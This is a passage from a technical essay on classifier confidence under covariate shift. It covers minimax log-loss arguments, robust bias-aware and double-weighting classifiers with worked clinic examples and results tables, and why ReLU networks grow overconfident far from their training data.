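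The proof relies on a theorem from *Game Theory, Maximum Entropy, Minimum Discrepancy and Robust Bayesian Decision Theory* (Grünwald and Dawid, 2004). Suppose the true distribution can be any member of a restricted set. Under fairly general conditions, the best prediction for the member with the highest entropy is also the minimax prediction, meaning that it minimizes the worst-case expected loss. For log loss, that prediction is the highest-entropy distribution. If the set consists of all distributions with certain fixed averages, this prediction has the same expected loss under every member. Any other prediction has a higher expected loss under the highest-entropy distribution, because log loss is a proper scoring rule. With no restrictions, the highest-entropy distribution is uniform.

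The theorem also shows that the minimax prediction depends on which distributions nature can choose, so even weak knowledge can rule out the uniform prediction. Suppose a clinic knows that at least 70% of its child patients have a condition, but knows nothing that distinguishes one child from another. Nature can then choose any rate from 70% to 100%, and the minimax prediction is 0.7, with a guaranteed loss of at most 0.88 bits.

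*Fairness for Robust Log Loss Classification* (Rezaei, Fathony and colleagues, 2019) describes a game with another restriction, that nature's labels must match certain statistics of the training data. When the model is scored on the training inputs, the minimax solution is logistic regression. This solution is defined only at those inputs, and Rezaei and colleagues extend its formula to other inputs by an "inductive assumption". Logistic regression can be very confident far from its training data, so a worst-case derivation does not by itself make a classifier conservative there.

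In Liu and colleagues' proof the two domains do not overlap, so every input is either inside or outside and one of the two weights in the solution is zero. If it is unclear whether an input near the edge of the training domain belongs inside, using intermediate weights generally does not give the minimax prediction. Suppose the learned probability is 0.9 and there is an even chance that the input lies outside, where an adversary chooses the label. The true probability of the favoured label could then be anything from 0.45 to 0.95. Since this range includes 0.5, the minimax prediction is still uniform, with a loss of 1 bit. An equal mixture of the learned and uniform predictions gives 0.7 and loses 1.19 bits in the worst case. The mixture would be correct if labels outside the domain were fair coin tosses, which is a much milder assumption than an adversary.

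### Why the predicted label usually stays the same

Shrinking toward the uniform distribution replaces each probability p_k by (1 − λ)p_k + λ/K, where λ runs from 0 (no change) to 1 (uniform). This multiplies the difference between any two labels' probabilities by 1 − λ, so for any λ below 1, the order of the labels and the 0-1 error stay the same, however much the log loss falls.

At λ = 1 all labels tie, so the classifier needs another way to choose. If we apply the worst-case argument directly to the 0-1 error, the best choice is a coin toss, because any fixed choice could be wrong every time, while a coin toss is wrong only half the time on average. But a coin toss does worse than the existing rule if that rule is right for 60% of children. The lemma for uniform predictions doesn't cover the 0-1 error, since it requires a strictly proper scoring rule.

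Shrinking toward unbalanced class frequencies, by contrast, can change the top label. With the 90/10 class frequencies used earlier, suppose the classifier gives the rare label 0.8 on some input. Shrinking reduces this to 0.8 − 0.7λ, which falls below one half when λ exceeds 0.43. Even a prediction of 0.99 for the rare label flips when λ exceeds 0.55. With two classes, every flip is toward the common label. This reduces the error rate if most of the flipped predictions were wrong and raises it if most were correct. If the rare label is a disease that is more common in the new region, the classifier may miss many cases it would otherwise have caught.

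Uniform shrinking can also change decisions when the threshold for acting isn't one half. Suppose a doctor treats anyone whose predicted risk is above 10%. A child with a predicted risk of 2% crosses that threshold once λ exceeds 1/6, and at λ = 1 the doctor treats every unfamiliar child. Whether this precaution is sensible or harmful depends on the downsides of treatment and of missed disease, which log loss doesn't take into account. If the amount of shrinkage varies between inputs, it can also change which predictions look most certain, and therefore which inputs a classifier abstains on if it has that option.

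### Regularities that nature ignores

The main objection to this argument is that real labels are not chosen by an adversary. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote to the 2022 version of their argument, where they call the uniform strategy conservative. The strategy assumes that nature always puts its probability on the class most unlike the model's prediction. For a cancer prognosis model, for example, that class would be a cancer that needs a completely different treatment. They add that a non-uniform prediction can be sensible when an unfamiliar input is related to a known class, as a pickup truck is to a truck.

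Suppose a ten-class image classifier can identify an unfamiliar picture as probably showing a road vehicle, but can't distinguish cars from trucks. It could assign probability 0.45 to each of these two classes and divide the remaining 0.1 equally among the other eight. Its log loss would be 1.15 bits if the picture shows a car or truck and 6.32 bits otherwise, compared with 3.32 bits for the uniform prediction. It would therefore have a lower average log loss than the uniform prediction if more than 58% of such pictures show cars or trucks.

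*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes a widely observed pattern in which models that are more accurate on data like their training data are also more accurate on shifted data. An adversary who could choose the labels freely would have no reason to preserve this pattern. However, the paper shows that noisy data and irrelevant features can be enough to reverse it, so that the models that do better on familiar data do worse on shifted data. Even when the correlation is positive, the best of several models could be right only 60% of the time in the new region, well below the accuracy it needs at 99% confidence.

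In *Beyond Discrepancy*, Bhattacharjee, Rittler and Chaudhuri (2024) study when a shared feature makes extrapolation reliable. They assume that the learner has a set of candidate features, at least one of which keeps the information needed to classify the training data, places every test input near some training inputs, and gives nearby training and test inputs the same best label. The original training and test inputs need not overlap at all. For example, a blood marker could indicate the same disease in adults and children even if every other measurement differs.

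Whether a learner can find such a feature depends on the available data. Bhattacharjee and colleagues give three examples with two candidate features, which one can adapt to the hospital:

- If only the blood marker predicts disease in adults, the labelled adult data are enough to choose it over a scan reading.
- If both predict disease in adults but the children's scan readings lie far outside the adult range, unlabelled data from children rule out the scan.
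- If both predict disease in adults and both have familiar values in children, but they point to different labels, only labelled data from children can decide.

They prove that extrapolation can succeed in cases like the first two with enough data, although the first case would be impossible according to an analysis based on density ratios. The third case is closest to the adversarial setting, because two rules fit all the training data but disagree about the children. Even there, a 50/50 prediction is appropriate only where the rules disagree. Where they agree, a confident prediction is justified by the assumption that one of them is right.

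The gain from extrapolation can be large when the model is right. As Ge and colleagues' result on reweighting showed, a correctly specified model can even apply its parameters to inputs outside the training support. The table gives the log loss in bits for three predictions, depending on how well the learned rule works in the new region:

| Probability given to the rule's label | Rule right 99% of the time | Rule right 50% of the time | Rule never right |
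|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.08 | 3.33 | 6.64 |
| 0.75 | 0.43 | 1.21 | 2.00 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

An adversary would choose the last column, which makes the uniform prediction best. A developer who considers the first two columns equally likely would do better by predicting 0.75, which has an expected loss of 0.82 bits, against 1.00 for the uniform prediction and 1.70 for the confident one. Anyone whose beliefs favour one label, even slightly, expects to do better by reporting those beliefs than by reporting 0.5. The uniform prediction limits the worst-case loss, but at the expense of a worse expected score. The 2018 review *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* similarly describes minimax methods in general as less powerful than standard methods when the standard assumptions hold.

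Worst-case predictions can also be conservative on too many inputs. Liu and Ziebart argue in *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views* (2017) that these predictions can become nearly uniform wherever training data are lacking, particularly when inputs have many features. Suppose a test input has ten independent features, each with a value half as common in training as in use. The whole input is then about a thousand times rarer in training than in use, even though no single feature value is unusual.

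Liu and Ziebart respond by letting the developer specify how far the training statistics generalise. In a simulated example with two features and 5% label noise, they gradually widened the region where they assumed these statistics held. Log loss on the test data first improved, then worsened when the region covered the whole test distribution. This is only one example, but it shows that the best setting can lie between extrapolating everywhere and not extrapolating at all.

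### Loss compared with what?

The recommendation also depends on how one measures the loss. Kouw and Loog (2017), in *Target contrastive pessimistic risk for robust domain adaptation*, again let an adversary choose the test labels, but measure a new classifier's loss relative to that of the classifier trained on the original data. They aim to change the original classifier only when doing so reduces the loss under every possible labelling.

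With log loss and no limits on the possible predictions, the only way to guarantee no deterioration is to keep the original prediction, even if it is 0.99, rather than move it to chance level. The probabilities in any prediction add up to 1, so every change gives at least one label a lower probability than before. In the worst case, that label is the true one, and the new prediction does worse than the original. Kouw and Loog's least-squares version can still improve on the original classifier because least-squares outputs may fall outside the range from 0 to 1, and correcting such outputs can reduce the squared error whatever the labels are.

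The uniform prediction is also minimax when the model is compared with a forecaster who knows the true label probabilities. The worst case is then one where a single label is certain, so the forecaster has zero loss and the comparison equals ordinary log loss. Loss measured without a baseline seems better for a clinic deciding how far to trust a probability. Loss relative to the original classifier suits a clinic that already uses one and wants to be sure that an update does no harm. The worst-case argument therefore supports predicting chance level only under a particular view of what counts as a loss.

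### Checking without labels

Defenders of the uniform prediction can reply that the developer cannot verify the optimistic assumptions. Suppose the developer knows exactly the distribution of labeled training data and the distribution of unlabeled test inputs. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove that the developer can still determine an arbitrary classifier's test accuracy only if this information, together with assumptions about the shift, determines the true label rule on the test inputs. Estimating accuracy is therefore as hard as finding the best classifier.

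Suppose half the patients in the training data are sick, and a symptom occurs in 90% of sick patients and 30% of healthy ones. A classifier predicts disease whenever the symptom is present. In the new clinic, the share of patients with the symptom rises from 60% to 80%. If the probability of disease given the symptom has stayed the same (covariate shift), the classifier is right 77.5% of the time. If disease has become more common but the symptom is still as frequent among sick patients and among healthy ones as before, it is right 86.7% of the time. The unlabelled data are identical in the two cases. If the classifier made every prediction with 99% confidence, its log loss would be worse than that of chance-level predictions in the first case and better in the second.

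If every test input lies within the training support, reweighted training data can still show the accuracy under covariate shift. The reply is therefore strongest outside the support and in regions with only a few training examples.

A classifier's confidence often remains useful for estimating its accuracy under shift. Garg and colleagues propose a method that chooses a confidence threshold on held-out training data so that the share of predictions below it equals the error rate. The share below the same threshold on unlabelled test data then estimates the new error rate. Across image and text benchmarks, these estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. This suggests that common shifts are much milder than the worst case, but Garg and colleagues stress that their method, like any other, must fail on some shifts. Without labels, the developer can't rule out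 that the current shift is one of them.

A few labels from the new region weaken the reply considerably. Suppose a classifier has 99% confidence in that region, and the developer wants to know whether it is right 60% or 95% of the time. The developer could label 20 random cases from the region and keep the confident predictions only if at least 17 are right. This test gives the wrong answer about 1.6% of the time, whichever accuracy is true. Twenty labels are often enough to tell whether extrapolation is clearly better or clearly worse than chance, though they cannot measure accuracy precisely.

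## Classifiers whose confidence follows the density ratio: derivation and controlled tests

A developer with no labels from a new region may still have unlabelled inputs from it and labelled training data from elsewhere. *Robust Classification Under Sample Selection Bias* (Liu and Ziebart, 2014) uses both to build the robust bias-aware classifier. Like the uniform prediction, this classifier solves a worst-case game, but the adversary's labels must agree with certain averages in the training data. Its predictions are confident where the training density is high relative to the test density, and approach chance level where the training density is relatively low.

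### The game and its solution

The averages come from a feature function f(x, y), which turns an input and a label into one or more numbers. A typical feature multiplies the label by a measurement such as blood pressure, so its average reflects how the two go together. Write c for the average of f over the training distribution. The classifier chooses label probabilities P̂(y | x), and the adversary then chooses label probabilities P̌(y | x) that make the log loss as large as possible:

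min over P̂, max over P̌ of E_q[−Σ_y P̌(y | x) log P̂(y | x)],

subject to E_p[Σ_y P̌(y | x) f(x, y)] = c.

The loss is an average over test inputs because the classifier will be used on them, while the constraint is an average over training inputs because those have the labels.

The next step removes one of the players. Log loss is a proper scoring rule, so the best reply to known label probabilities is to report them, and the expected loss is then their entropy. Grünwald and Dawid's theorem allows the players to swap turns, which leaves a single maximisation:

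max over P of E_q[−Σ_y P(y | x) log P(y | x)], subject to E_p[Σ_y P(y | x) f(x, y)] = c.

Of all the label rules that match the training averages, the solution is the one that is most uncertain on the test inputs.

To find it, attach a multiplier θ to the averages and a multiplier λ(x) to the requirement that the probabilities at x add up to 1. Setting the derivative with respect to P(y | x) to zero gives

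−q(x) log P(y | x) − q(x) + p(x) θ·f(x, y) + λ(x) = 0.

Dividing by q(x) and normalising gives

P(y | x) = exp{[p(x)/q(x)] θ·f(x, y)} / Σ_y′ exp{[p(x)/q(x)] θ·f(x, y′)}.

Without the density ratio, this would be logistic regression with the score θ·f(x, y). The ratio of training density p(x) to test density q(x) appears because certainty at x reduces the entropy in proportion to q(x) but helps to match the averages in proportion to p(x).

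### The same child at different clinics

With two classes, the log-odds of the favoured label equal the density ratio times the difference between the two scores. In the two-region example with this difference fixed at 3, the ratio for adults (region A) is 0.98/0.50 = 1.96, so the log-odds are 5.88 and the confidence is about 0.997. For children (region B), the ratio is 0.02/0.50 = 0.04, so the log-odds are 0.12 and the confidence is about 0.53. Ordinary logistic regression with the same scores would give a confidence of 0.95 in both regions. The predicted label is the same in every case, because a positive ratio doesn't change the order of the scores.

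Low training density alone does not reduce the confidence. Suppose children make up 2% of the training data, as before, but only 2% of the clinic's patients too. The ratio is then 1 and the confidence for a child is 0.95. If children are 10% of the clinic's patients, it is 0.65. If they are 0.5%, the ratio is 4 and the confidence exceeds 0.9999, although the classifier has seen no more children than before. (Refitting would also change θ, which these figures hold fixed.)

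This is reasonable if the aim is a low average loss, since mistakes on 0.5% of patients add little to it. But the classifier's confidence is a poor guide to how much can be learned about a particular child from the training data. Liu and Ziebart note that the prediction is uniform where the training density is zero and nearly certain where the test density approaches zero. An input that is rare in both distributions can therefore get a confident prediction, which someone who wants a general measure of unfamiliarity might not expect.

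### Fitting without test labels

The multipliers θ are also the values that maximise the expected log-likelihood on the test distribution. Computing that likelihood seems to require test labels, but its gradient does not. Differentiating log P̂ brings out a factor p(x)/q(x), which turns the average over test inputs into an average over training inputs:

gradient = c − E_p[Σ_y P̂(y | x) f(x, y)].

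The gradient is the feature average in the training data minus the average the model predicts for the same inputs. The algorithm starts at θ = 0, where every prediction is uniform, and adjusts θ until the two averages agree. The problem is convex, so the algorithm reaches the global optimum. A child counts once in the gradient, rather than 25 times, which avoids the variance of importance weights.

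Suppose the only feature is whether the label agrees with the rule learned from adults, and that this rule is right for 99% of adults and 60% of children. The feature averages 0.982 over the training data. If this average is known exactly, the fitted confidence is 0.992 for adults and 0.524 for children, and the average log loss at the clinic is 0.53 bits. The classifier with one confidence for everyone had a log loss of 0.73 bits, even with importance weights.

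The result is much worse if the rule is right for 95% of children. The training average rises to 0.989, and the solution matches it mainly by raising the confidence for adults to 0.9985, while the confidence for children only reaches 0.533. The average loss is 0.51 bits, compared with 0.21 for the unweighted classifier. Liu and Ziebart warn that the robust model can push its certainty away from the test distribution like this, and advise choosing features that prevent it.

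The developer can calculate these losses in advance. The solution has the same expected test loss under every label rule that matches the training averages, and that loss equals the entropy of the solution's predictions on the test inputs. With two classes, the expected loss therefore can't exceed 1 bit. This guarantee requires covariate shift, an exact density ratio and exact averages.

Because the averages have sampling errors, Liu and Ziebart only require the model to match them approximately, which adds a penalty on large values of θ. This penalty matters most when a feature applies to only one region. Suppose the developer adds a feature for whether a patient is a child whose label agrees with the rule. Matching its average exactly would set the confidence for children to the share of children in the training data whose labels agree with the rule, whatever the density ratio. If the training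 data contained two children and the rule was right for both, the confidence would be 1, as in ordinary maximum likelihood.

A slack about as large as the sampling error keeps the robust classifier from having to be confident about children when the data include only two. Among 100 records, two of them children, the new feature averages 0.02 if the rule is right for both, and a 50/50 prediction implies an average of 0.01. The sampling error is slightly more than 0.01, so the slack allows the 50/50 prediction. With 10,000 records, 200 of them children, and a rule that is right for 95% of the children, the sampling error is about 0.0014, and the confidence for children must be at least 0.88. The classifier can thus become confident about children when the data justify it, provided the features distinguish them from adults.

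### Importance weighting as a special case

Liu and Ziebart also prove that importance weighting solves a version of the same game. Suppose the developer assumes that the reweighted training averages are correct for the test distribution, and requires the adversary to match those instead:

E_q[Σ_y P̌(y | x) f(x, y)] = E_p[(q(x)/p(x)) f(x, y)].

The loss and the constraint are now both averages over test inputs, so the density ratio drops out of the solution, leaving logistic regression fitted to the reweighted training data. The two methods therefore differ in which averages they rely on for the constraint. Importance weighting relies on an estimate for the test distribution that may depend on two children, while the robust classifier relies only on averages over the training distribution.

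Segovia-Martín, Mazuelas and Liu (2023), in *Double-Weighting for Covariate Shift Adaptation*, combine the two. Each training example gets a weight β(x) when the method computes the averages, and each test input gets a weight α(x) that multiplies its scores. The averages remain unbiased if α(x)q(x) = β(x)p(x). Importance weighting sets α to 1 and β to q(x)/p(x), and the robust classifier sets α to p(x)/q(x) and β to 1. Double weighting uses a constant C:

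β(x) = min(q(x)/p(x), C), α(x) = min(C p(x)/q(x), 1).

No training weight can exceed C. Where the cap applies, the test weight falls below 1 to compensate. With C = 5, a child gets a training weight of 5 instead of 25, and a test weight of 0.2. The limit of 1 on α also prevents near-certain predictions on inputs that are much rarer in use than in training.

The table shows the effect of C with 98 adults and two children in the training data and a score difference of 3:

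| Method | Child's training weight | Child's test weight | Effective sample size | Confidence, adult | Confidence, child |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance weighting (C = 25) | 25 | 1 | 8 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Double weighting, C = 10 | 10 | 0.4 | 22 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| Double weighting, C = 5 | 5 | 0.2 | 48 | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| Double weighting, C = 1 | 1 | 0.04 | 98 | 0.95 | 0.53 |
| Robust classifier | 1 | 0.04 | 100 | 0.997 | 0.53 |

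A smaller C gives more precise averages but less confidence for children. Segovia-Martín and colleagues express this tradeoff with a parameter D, where C is the largest density ratio divided by √D. Their error bound shrinks as if the training set were D times as large. With C = 5, D is 25, but the effective sample size rises only sixfold. The two differ because the bound considers only the largest weight. The bound also measures error relative to the best worst-case loss, which can rise as the test weights flatten the predictions. Segovia-Martín and colleagues choose D by fitting the model at several values and keeping the one with the lowest worst-case loss, which requires no test labels.

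With exact averages and agreement with the adult rule as the only feature, the average log loss at the clinic, in bits, is:

| Method | Rule right for 60% of children | Rule right for 95% of children |
|---|---|---|
| No weighting | 1.21 | 0.21 |
| Importance weighting | 0.73 | 0.19 |
| Double weighting, C = 5 | 0.54 | 0.23 |
| Robust classifier | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Uniform prediction | 1.00 | 1.00 |

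Double weighting is close to the best method in both columns, but it is overconfident in the second, where its confidence for adults is 0.99998 and the rule is right for only 99% of them. The example leaves out sampling error, which would hurt importance weighting most.

### Four datasets with constructed shifts

Liu and Ziebart tested the robust classifier on four public datasets from the UCI machine learning repository. The tasks were to recognise poisonous mushrooms, acceptable cars, winning tic-tac-toe positions and recommended nursery applications, each reduced to two classes. They gave the examples random sampling probabilities, used these to draw a biased training set and tested on an unbiased sample, repeating this 50 times per dataset. They used simple estimates of the two densities and limited the ratio between them to reduce the effect of estimation errors.

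The robust classifier had a significantly lower log loss than the uniform prediction on all four datasets. Logistic regression, with or without importance weighting, was significantly worse than uniform on the first three and better than the robust classifier on Nursery. The published comparison is a chart, but Liu and Ziebart gave figures for a similar test, also with unbiased test samples, in their reply to the reviewers of *Robust Classification Under Sample Selection Bias*. In bits:

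| Dataset | Robust classifier | Importance weighting | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 0.95 | 2.98 | 3.90 |
| Car | 0.78 | 1.25 | 1.24 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 0.97 | 1.17 | 1.12 |
| Nursery | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

One reviewer objected that the method was usually only marginally better than a uniform prediction, and asked whether the constructed shifts had made the problem too difficult. Liu and Ziebart replied that even a marginal improvement is hard to achieve when other methods do so badly, and that real systems need predictors that can answer "I don't know".

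On Mushroom, the robust classifier beats importance weighting by 2.03 bits, but a uniform prediction, which needs no data, would beat it by 1.98 bits. The robust classifier retains much information about the labels only on Car and Nursery. However, the developer doesn't know in advance which dataset will behave like Nursery. Liu and Ziebart found that the other two methods needed heavy regularisation to avoid extremely high losses, and there were no test labels for choosing its strength. The robust classifier needed only a mild penalty, which they set from the sampling error of the training averages.

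Results also varied between samples, which the averages don't show. On Car, importance weighting beat the robust classifier in some of the 50 samples and had a much higher loss in many others. The shifts were random, so in some samples the patterns in the training data happened to hold in the test data too.

### Error rates in 21 scenarios

Segovia-Martín and colleagues compared error rates in 21 scenarios, each repeated 100 times. For 16 of these, they took four datasets and created four shifts in each by sampling training and test inputs with different probabilities, depending on whether a feature or the first principal component (the direction in which the inputs vary most) was above its median. The other five are tasks from 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online messages in which the training and test messages come from different periods.

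The robust classifier had a lower error than importance weighting in 11 scenarios, a higher error in 8 and the same error in 2. Most differences were between one and three percentage points, though on one version of the Blood dataset the robust classifier had an error of 34% and importance weighting 55%. The log-loss version of double weighting had a lower error than importance weighting in 20 scenarios. It had a lower error than the robust classifier in 19 and tied with it in 2.

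The next table averages the errors over the scenarios for each dataset, in percent. The fourth column sets all test weights to 1 but otherwise uses the same training procedure as double weighting. The last column gives the error from always predicting the more common class in the full dataset:

| Dataset | Importance weighting | Robust classifier | Double weighting, test weights set to 1 | Double weighting | Always the common class |
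|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood | 46 | 39 | 36 | 33 | 24 |
| Breast cancer | 5 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 35 |
| Haberman | 43 | 40 | 41 | 32 | 24 |
| Ringnorm | 29 | 27 | 27 | 25 | 50 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 40 | 41 | 20 | 17 | 45 |

On 20 Newsgroups, most of the improvement has little to do with conservative output. The error falls from 40% to 20% with all test weights set to 1, and the test weights reduce it by only another three points. The first 20 points must come from other parts of the procedure, such as how it estimates the training weights and sets the regularisation. The test weights matter more on Haberman, where they reduce the error from 41% to 32%. But always predicting the common class would probably do better on both Haberman and Blood, unless the sampling changed the class frequencies a lot.

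Error rates also test these methods indirectly. Once the parameters are fixed, scaling the scores at an input by the density ratio does not change the predicted label, so the ratio can affect the error only by changing which parameters the method learns. The 11–8 result gives little reason to expect this to reduce error consistently, and it does not measure the quality of the probabilities.

A version of the game that uses 0-1 error instead of log loss gives a somewhat better result. Liu and Ziebart (2017) compared this version with the same game played on the training distribution, which ignores the shift. Accounting for the shift raised accuracy on all four datasets, by one to five percentage points.

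### Too many features to be confident

With many features, the robust classifier's predictions can become nearly uniform, as they did in an experiment with translated documents in Liu and Ziebart's 2017 paper. The task was to assign each document to one of six categories, using versions of it in two languages. At test time, one of the languages was replaced by another, so a classifier trained on English and French might be tested on German and French. A uniform prediction has a loss of 2.58 bits. Across four such changes of language, the robust classifier's loss was between 2.38 and 2.54 bits, only slightly better than uniform. Logistic regression had a loss of between 6.5 and 12.7 bits, and importance weighting between 6.2 and 10.4.

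That paper's remedy is to divide the features into groups, called views, and let the developer assume that some views carry over to the test distribution. The score for such a view uses the density ratio for that view alone. Suppose a blood marker has the same distribution at the hospital and the clinic, and accounts for 2 of the 3 points in a child's score difference. Its ratio is 1, and the ratio for the remaining features is still 0.04. The log-odds are then 1 × 2 + 0.04 × 1 = 2.04, and the confidence is 0.88 instead of 0.53. In the document experiment, treating the unchanged language as such a view reduced the loss to between 1.69 and 1.96 bits.

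This reintroduces some of the risks of importance weighting. The method reweights the training data to estimate how the marker relates to the label at the clinic, so if age and the marker are independent, each child again counts 25 times. The developer must also decide which views carry over. For the UCI datasets, Liu and Ziebart chose features whose distributions were similar in training and test. But a feature with a familiar distribution may still mean something different for children than for adults, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues' examples showed.

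The UCI experiments in the same paper also show that the 1-bit guarantee can fail in practice. On Spam, a two-class task with 57 features, the original robust classifier lost 1.80 bits, far more than the 1 bit a uniform prediction would lose. Importance weighting lost 0.97 bits, and the version with views lost 0.85. The guarantee depends on accurate ratios and averages, and here the method had to estimate both from 100 training and 100 test examples.

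### More constraints through kernels

Giving the adversary more averages to match can also make the robust classifier more informative. *Kernel Robust Bias-Aware Prediction under Covariate Shift* (Liu, Fathony and Ziebart, 2017) illustrates this with two overlapping distributions. With simple features, the predictions were nearly uniform on the test inputs, averaging 0.93 bits of entropy and a log loss of 0.74. Adding squares, cubes and products of the inputs reduced the entropy to 0.73 and the loss to 0.53, mostly by making the classifier more certain where the two distributions overlapped.

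A kernel, which is a function that measures the similarity of two examples, lets this method use a large or even infinite set of features without computing each one. The usual theorem behind kernel methods expresses the solution in terms of the examples that define the loss, which here would be labelled test examples. Liu, Fathony and Ziebart prove a version that uses labelled training examples instead and multiplies the result by the density ratio.

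They also show that the log loss and error rate converge to their best possible values if the kernel is sufficiently rich, the density ratio is exact and the densities are positive everywhere. So with unlimited data, the robust classifier stops being conservative wherever training data exist. This fits the example with a separate feature for children, where enough data raised the classifier's confidence.

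They compared the methods on six tasks, using 200 training and 200 test examples for the first four. For Vehicle, Segment and Sat, they constructed the shift by biased sampling. For Abalone, they trained on infant shellfish and tested on adults. For the two handwriting tasks, which use digits from the MNIST collection, they added noise to the test images. Log loss is in bits:

| Task | Uniform prediction | Robust | Kernel robust | Importance weighting with kernel | Accuracy of kernel robust |
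|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 2.00 | 1.94 | 1.92 | 87.69 | 38% |
| Segment | 2.81 | 2.55 | 2.53 | 83.75 | 71% |
| Sat | 2.81 | 2.57 | 2.44 | 111.57 | 33% |
| Abalone | 1.58 | 1.59 | 1.58 | 6.91 | 46% |
| 7 or 9 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.49 | 87% |
| 3 or 8 | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 88% |

The kernel made the robust classifier's predictions noticeably more informative on the handwriting tasks, where the competing methods also did reasonably well. On the first four tasks, the robust classifier's predictions stayed fairly close to uniform, while importance weighting failed badly.

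Conservative predictions can withhold a lot of information. On Segment, the kernel robust classifier chose the right one of seven labels 71% of the time, yet its log loss was 2.53 bits, only 0.28 bits better than uniform. If it had kept the same labels, stated a confidence of 0.71 and divided the rest equally, its loss would have been 1.62 bits. Logistic regression with the same kind of kernel was almost as accurate, at 70%, but was so overconfident that its log loss was 9.62 bits. Excessive caution increased log loss much less than overconfidence did, but a small number of labels from the test distribution could have improved either classifier considerably.

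### Learning the ratio in deep networks

These methods need the ratio of test density to training density before they can make a prediction, and this ratio is very hard to estimate for images. *KMM-CP* (2026) proves that an estimate from a classifier that separates test inputs from training inputs can be badly wrong where training data are scarce, even if the classifier's error is small. For example, if the correct probability that a child comes from the test set is about 0.96 and the classifier gives 0.99, the estimated ratio is 99 instead of 25.

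The robust classifier is less sensitive to this error because it uses the inverse ratio, which falls only from 0.04 to 0.01. With a score difference of 3, the confidence changes from 0.53 to 0.51. It is more sensitive on inputs that are common in training and rare in use, where a similar error can multiply the scores several times. More training examples don't necessarily help. *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) points out that, in importance weighting, an error in the learned ratio leaves a bias that persists however much data arrives, unless the ratio itself converges to the true one.

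Wang, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Calibrated Uncertainties for Domain Shift*, train the two networks together. One learns the features and scores for the labels, and the other learns to distinguish training images from test images. The second network's output supplies the ratio that multiplies the scores. This network is trained partly on the labelling task, so the ratio adjusts to improve labelling. The method also includes a term that discourages extreme confidence in any class.

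They tested the method on ImageNetV2, a newer set of test photographs for the ImageNet classes, and grouped the images by the share of human annotators who had recognised the listed class. On the hardest images, which at most 20% of annotators recognised, the expected calibration error was 0.27 for an ordinary network and 0.01 for theirs. On the easiest images, the errors were 0.03 and 0.002. Temperature scaling, which divides all scores by one constant, barely improved the ordinary network's calibration in either group. On three other image collections, their method was also better calibrated than the ordinary network, though it tended to be underconfident.

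It is less clear that the density ratio explains these results. Wang and colleagues concede that their learned values are not guaranteed to match the true ratios, and that joint training makes the values lose their original properties as density ratios. The values mostly lie between 0.1 and 10, so with a score difference of 3 the confidence would seldom fall below 0.57. They tend to be lower for images that people find hard, but an image can be hard because it is blurred or cluttered rather than because similar images were rare in training.

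Wang and colleagues also used the method for self-training, in which a network labels test images itself and then trains on the labels it is most confident about. On VisDA, where the training images are computer-generated and the test images are photographs, the method reached 83.8% accuracy, compared with 78.1% for an earlier self-training method. More cautious confidence can therefore change the predicted labels if it determines which examples the network learns from next. Most of the improvement disappeared when they fixed the ratio at 1 or removed the extra term against extreme confidence.

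## What ordinary classifiers do far from their training data

Most classifiers have no density ratio or similar device to lower their confidence on unfamiliar inputs. Findings differ on what they do instead. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that a very common type of neural network becomes almost certain of one class as an input moves away from the training data in nearly any direction. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) reports that predictions tend to move toward the training set's class frequencies as inputs become less like the training data. Both results can hold for the same network because they concern different ways of being far from the training data.

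### Why ReLU networks become certain

A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. A network that alternates ReLUs with weighted sums is piecewise linear, meaning that it divides the input space into a finite number of flat-sided regions and the score for every class is a linear function of the input within each region. The network remains piecewise linear if it also has convolutional layers, residual connections or pooling.

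Hein and colleagues' proof multiplies an input x by a growing number α, which traces a ray from the origin. The regions are convex, so a ray that leaves a region cannot return to it. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray eventually enters one that it never leaves. From then on, each class score is a constant plus a slope times α. The score with the largest slope eventually exceeds the others by a growing margin, so the probability of its class tends to 1.

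The theorem requires that no two classes have the same linear part in any region. Hein and colleagues consider this a very weak condition for a trained network, and if it fails in one region, the conclusion fails only there. The theorem also excludes directions in which the two steepest slopes are equal, but a randomly chosen direction has zero probability of being one of these.

Suppose a network predicts a disease from one blood measurement x, expressed in standard deviations from the training average, and nearly all training values lie between −2 and 2. Its log-odds for the disease are

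−1.5 + 1.5 max(0, x + 1) − max(0, x − 1).

At x = 2 the predicted probability of disease is 0.88. Above x = 1 the log-odds rise by 0.5 per unit, so the probability is 0.993 at x = 8 and 0.99995 at x = 18. If a patient with x = 18 is healthy, the log loss is 14.4 bits, and the loss for a healthy patient keeps growing as x increases. Below x = −1 the logits of the two classes have the same slope, which is exceptional, so the log-odds stay at −1.5 and the network gives "healthy" a probability of 0.82 however low the measurement is.

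Temperature scaling doesn't prevent the problem. Dividing the log-odds by 2 only moves the point where the network reaches a probability of 0.99995 from x = 18 to x = 38. But the theorem concerns confidence, not accuracy, so near-certainty at x = 18 may be correct if the risk of disease keeps rising with the measurement.

Other activation functions can cause similar behaviour. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) tested the GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU. A single GELU unit flattens out on one side, but the outputs of a whole GELU network diverged on both sides.

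In contrast, Hein and colleagues prove that a radial basis function network returns to chance level far from the training data. Its class scores are weighted sums of bumps centred on the training inputs, so every score is close to zero far from all of those inputs. For example, if there are two classes, each bump has height exp(−d²) at distance d, and the absolute differences between the two classes' weights add up to 10, then the probabilities are within 0.01 of one half when the nearest training input is at least 2.5 units away.

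### The outer cells of a forest

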